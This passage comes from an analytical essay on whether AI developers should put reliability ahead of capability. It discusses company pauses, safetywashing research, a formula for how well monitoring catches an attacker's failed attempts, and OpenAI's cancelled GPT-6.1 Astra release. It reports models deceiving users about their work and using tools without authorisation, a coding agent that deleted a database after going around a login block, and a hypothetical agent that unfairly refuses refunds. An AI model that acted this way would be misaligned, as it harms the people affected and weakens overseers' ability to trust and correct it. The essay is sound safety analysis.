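Another risk is that a careful developer stops while a careless one carries on. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this could put the two companies on different release schedules while both prepare to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had anticipated the problem a year earlier in its safety framework, writing that if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reports that critics objected to the clause. They had good reason, because it lets a company relax a requirement when a rival behaves badly, which is when people most need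 that requirement.

This danger is much smaller for limits on deployment. An airline that waits a year before automating refunds loses some savings, but it doesn't give anyone else a technological lead. Competition is a serious obstacle only to holding back models, and the usual answer is for developers or governments to act together. OpenAI has promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that slows its own progress. It is also working with other leading developers on voluntary standards. These are promises to seek an agreement, so they don't yet bind anyone.

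Short pauses are evidently possible without an agreement. After OpenAI's models were involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped training new models for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had learned of the breach a week after it happened. It used the pause to add monitoring of its agents and to isolate its test environments better, and the release of GPT-6 Astra slipped by some weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* connects the new safeguards to the breach and to early signs that Astra might pass the company's threshold for critical cyber risk. A two-week pause is weak evidence that a company could sustain the six-month pause that the 2023 letter requested, let alone wait until agents become reliable.

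### Whether companies will fix reliability without help

People who fund AI safety research have a different reason to doubt that reliability should come first. Companies already have a commercial incentive to improve it, because unreliable products lose customers, so a charity's money might achieve more on problems that no customer will pay to solve.

There is certainly demand for more reliable AI. In an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, cited by both Rabanser and colleagues and *AI's Reliability Gap*, unreliability was the most common worry about AI. *AI's Reliability Gap* also cites a study of 100,000 software developers, in which coding agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. Many things could explain the difference, including slow approval processes and a lack of demand for more software. If the need to check unreliable code explains even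 part of it, a company that solved the problem would have a valuable product.

Ren, Basart and colleagues had raised a related concern in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined models' results on standard benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed it. Many followed it closely, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. The choice of formula sometimes affected the finding, as Brier scores closely tracked capability but a measure of calibration error did not. Ren and colleagues urged safety researchers to concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically with general progress.

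By that standard, Princeton's overall reliability score is a poor target for safety funding because it closely tracks average success. Consistency is a better target because it tracks average success much less closely. But a correlation across models doesn't show that greater capability caused the improvement in reliability, since the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety. And a property that improves with every new model can still be far short of what a hospital or an airline needs.

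Rabanser and colleagues partly answer the argument about commercial incentives. They suspect that developers trained recent models for calibration and obedience to rules, where the gains were clearest, but can't confirm this because the training is secret. Consistency and discrimination lag behind, either because they are harder to improve or because companies aren't yet trying very hard. Commercial pressure therefore doesn't seem to improve every part of reliability equally.

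Commercial pressure probably works best on failures that customers notice. A buyer can tell an agent that fails once in ten requests from one that fails once in 50. Few buyers will pay for the many runs needed to check the rate of severe failures, and the victim is often someone else, such as a passenger whose passport details the agent reveals. A developer gains little from improvements that customers can't see. Independent tests, shared incident records and better methods for estimating rare failures are therefore more promising uses of safety funding than helping companies make their agents finish ordinary tasks more often.

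Funding reliability research could also speed up the development of more capable models. Rabanser and colleagues expect this effect because developers need to know where agents fail in order to improve them. They mean to reassure people who see reliability as a distraction, but the prospect might worry someone who signed the 2023 letter.

### When a dependable system is more dangerous

The most serious objection to putting reliability first is that greater reliability could increase the harm AI does. Reliability tests don't show whether a system has good goals, and people give more freedom to systems that seem dependable. If a system's goals are bad, becoming more reliable gives it more opportunities to act on them.

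Suppose the airline's agent learned in training to keep complaints low. It might wrongly refuse refunds to customers who are unlikely to complain, such as those who write hesitantly or have never asked for one before. While the agent still makes frequent mistakes, staff approve each of its decisions, and someone may spot the pattern. As the agent becomes more reliable, it answers consistently, copes with any wording and hardly ever generates a complaint. The airline therefore stops checking most of its decisions, and the unfair refusals go through.

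Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that developers could train for high reliability scores without fixing the causes of failure, and that companies could use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early. They recommend treating reliability as necessary but not sufficient for deployment, alongside human oversight and monitoring. The advice is sensible, but a manager eager to launch an agent may treat passing a reliability threshold as permission to deploy.

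*AI's Reliability Gap* inadvertently provides another argument against improving reliability. It expresses doubt that AI could take over the world, because that would require thousands or even millions of difficult actions without a serious mistake, and current models can't dependably finish office work. If so, making AI more reliable would remove something that now protects people. The same small gains in reliability at each step that help an agent rebook a tour group would help it break into a bank, whether it has harmful goals of its own or is obeying a criminal.

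How much protection unreliability gives depends on whether anyone notices the failed attempts. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or someone catches them after a failed one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure gets the attacker caught with probability d, the chance that they succeed before being caught is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Half of failures get the attacker caught | 1% of failures get the attacker caught |
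|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 99% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99.99% |

An attacker whose agent usually fails has only a 2% chance of succeeding under good monitoring. Poor monitoring raises that to 50%, so the agent's unreliability is then not much of a safeguard. Once the agent works nearly every time, monitoring for failed attempts hardly helps, because there are so few. The objection that reliability can remove a real safeguard is therefore correct, but only where good monitoring was already in place.

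Some of the proposals are more likely than others to help people do harm. Research that makes agents more dependable over long tasks could also make harmful projects easier. A limit on deployment keeps some agents out of use without making any agent more reliable, but it becomes dangerous if people stop monitoring agents because they passed it. Holding back a more capable model because it is unreliable may even delay harmful projects.

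The main reply is that people can't oversee unpredictable systems either. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats predictability as a condition of human control, whatever the system's goals are. Accidental errors also make deliberate wrongdoing harder to detect. Suppose the airline's agent handles 10,000 requests and accidentally makes a wrongful payment in 1% of them. The airline would expect about 100 wrongful payments, give or take about 10. If the agent also sent ten payments to the wrong people on purpose, the total of 110 would look unremarkable. If accidents happened only once in 10,000 requests, the airline would expect one wrongful payment, and a total of 11 would prompt an investigation.

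Testing a system's goals also requires the system to be somewhat reliable. If an agent refuses a harmful request in one wording and accepts it in another, a good result on the first wording is poor evidence of how the agent will behave later. A consistent agent is easier to judge, whether its goals are good or bad. However, more consistency on the test wouldn't expose an agent that can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then.

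This reply justifies some kinds of reliability work better than others. Forecasts from a separate program, limits on how severe an agent's failures can be, and accurate records of what it did help the people who supervise it, even if its goals are wrong. A higher success rate on long unsupervised tasks mainly increases what the agent can do. The agent's own statements of confidence help supervisors only if they are honest. If the worry is misalignment or misuse, reliability research should favour the tools that help supervisors, and a deployer shouldn't grant an agent more freedom without separate evidence about its goals.

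### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a version of this choice in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex after internal tests. According to Zeff's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also worse than its immediate predecessor in two respects, and judged it not reliable enough to release safely.

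The first problem was that the model sometimes deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. The second concerned what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model would continue with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI found these faults while testing alignment, but a deployer using Pan and colleagues' broad definition of failure would also count them as reliability failures. False reports are especially damaging because they undermine other safeguards. If the airline's agent falsely reports that it checked a customer's identity, staff who rely on its summary will approve a refund they should have stopped.

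The case is also evidence against the idea that capability brings reliability. Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an agent finish a long job despite obstacles, but it can also lead the agent to go around an obstacle that someone put there for a reason. The coding agent that destroyed PocketOS's database was being persistent when it met a login problem and went looking for another token.

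So OpenAI kept back a more capable model because people couldn't depend on it, which is what Rabanser and colleagues recommend for deployment. It also applies a similar rule at an earlier stage, describing an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block the model even from internal use. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day news of the cancellation broke, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would limit training as well as release, and so would come closer to holding models back. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and its guidelines as a starting point.

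The cancellation doesn't show that OpenAI puts reliability ahead of capability in general. Zeff reports that the company intended to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model. OpenAI may have fixed the faults in that time, or it may have been unwilling to wait much longer even if faults remained. Outsiders could tell only by comparing the results of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests of deception and unauthorised action. The decision also provides no evidence of how the company divides its researchers between reliability and capability.

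If OpenAI's rule is that a new model must be no worse than the last one, it prevents backsliding but doesn't guarantee that either model is dependable enough for a particular job. The airline would still have to set its own target and test the model against it.

OpenAI had reasons besides safety to cancel the release. Business customers would soon have noticed an agent that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work, and some would have held OpenAI responsible for the damage. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, as pressure grew on the industry to answer for misuse of its models. The decision may still have been sincere, but safety and commercial interest both favored it. OpenAI's priorities would be easier to judge from its decision about a model that customers liked, that had no successor nearly ready, and that failed only in rare cases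 customers were unlikely to notice.
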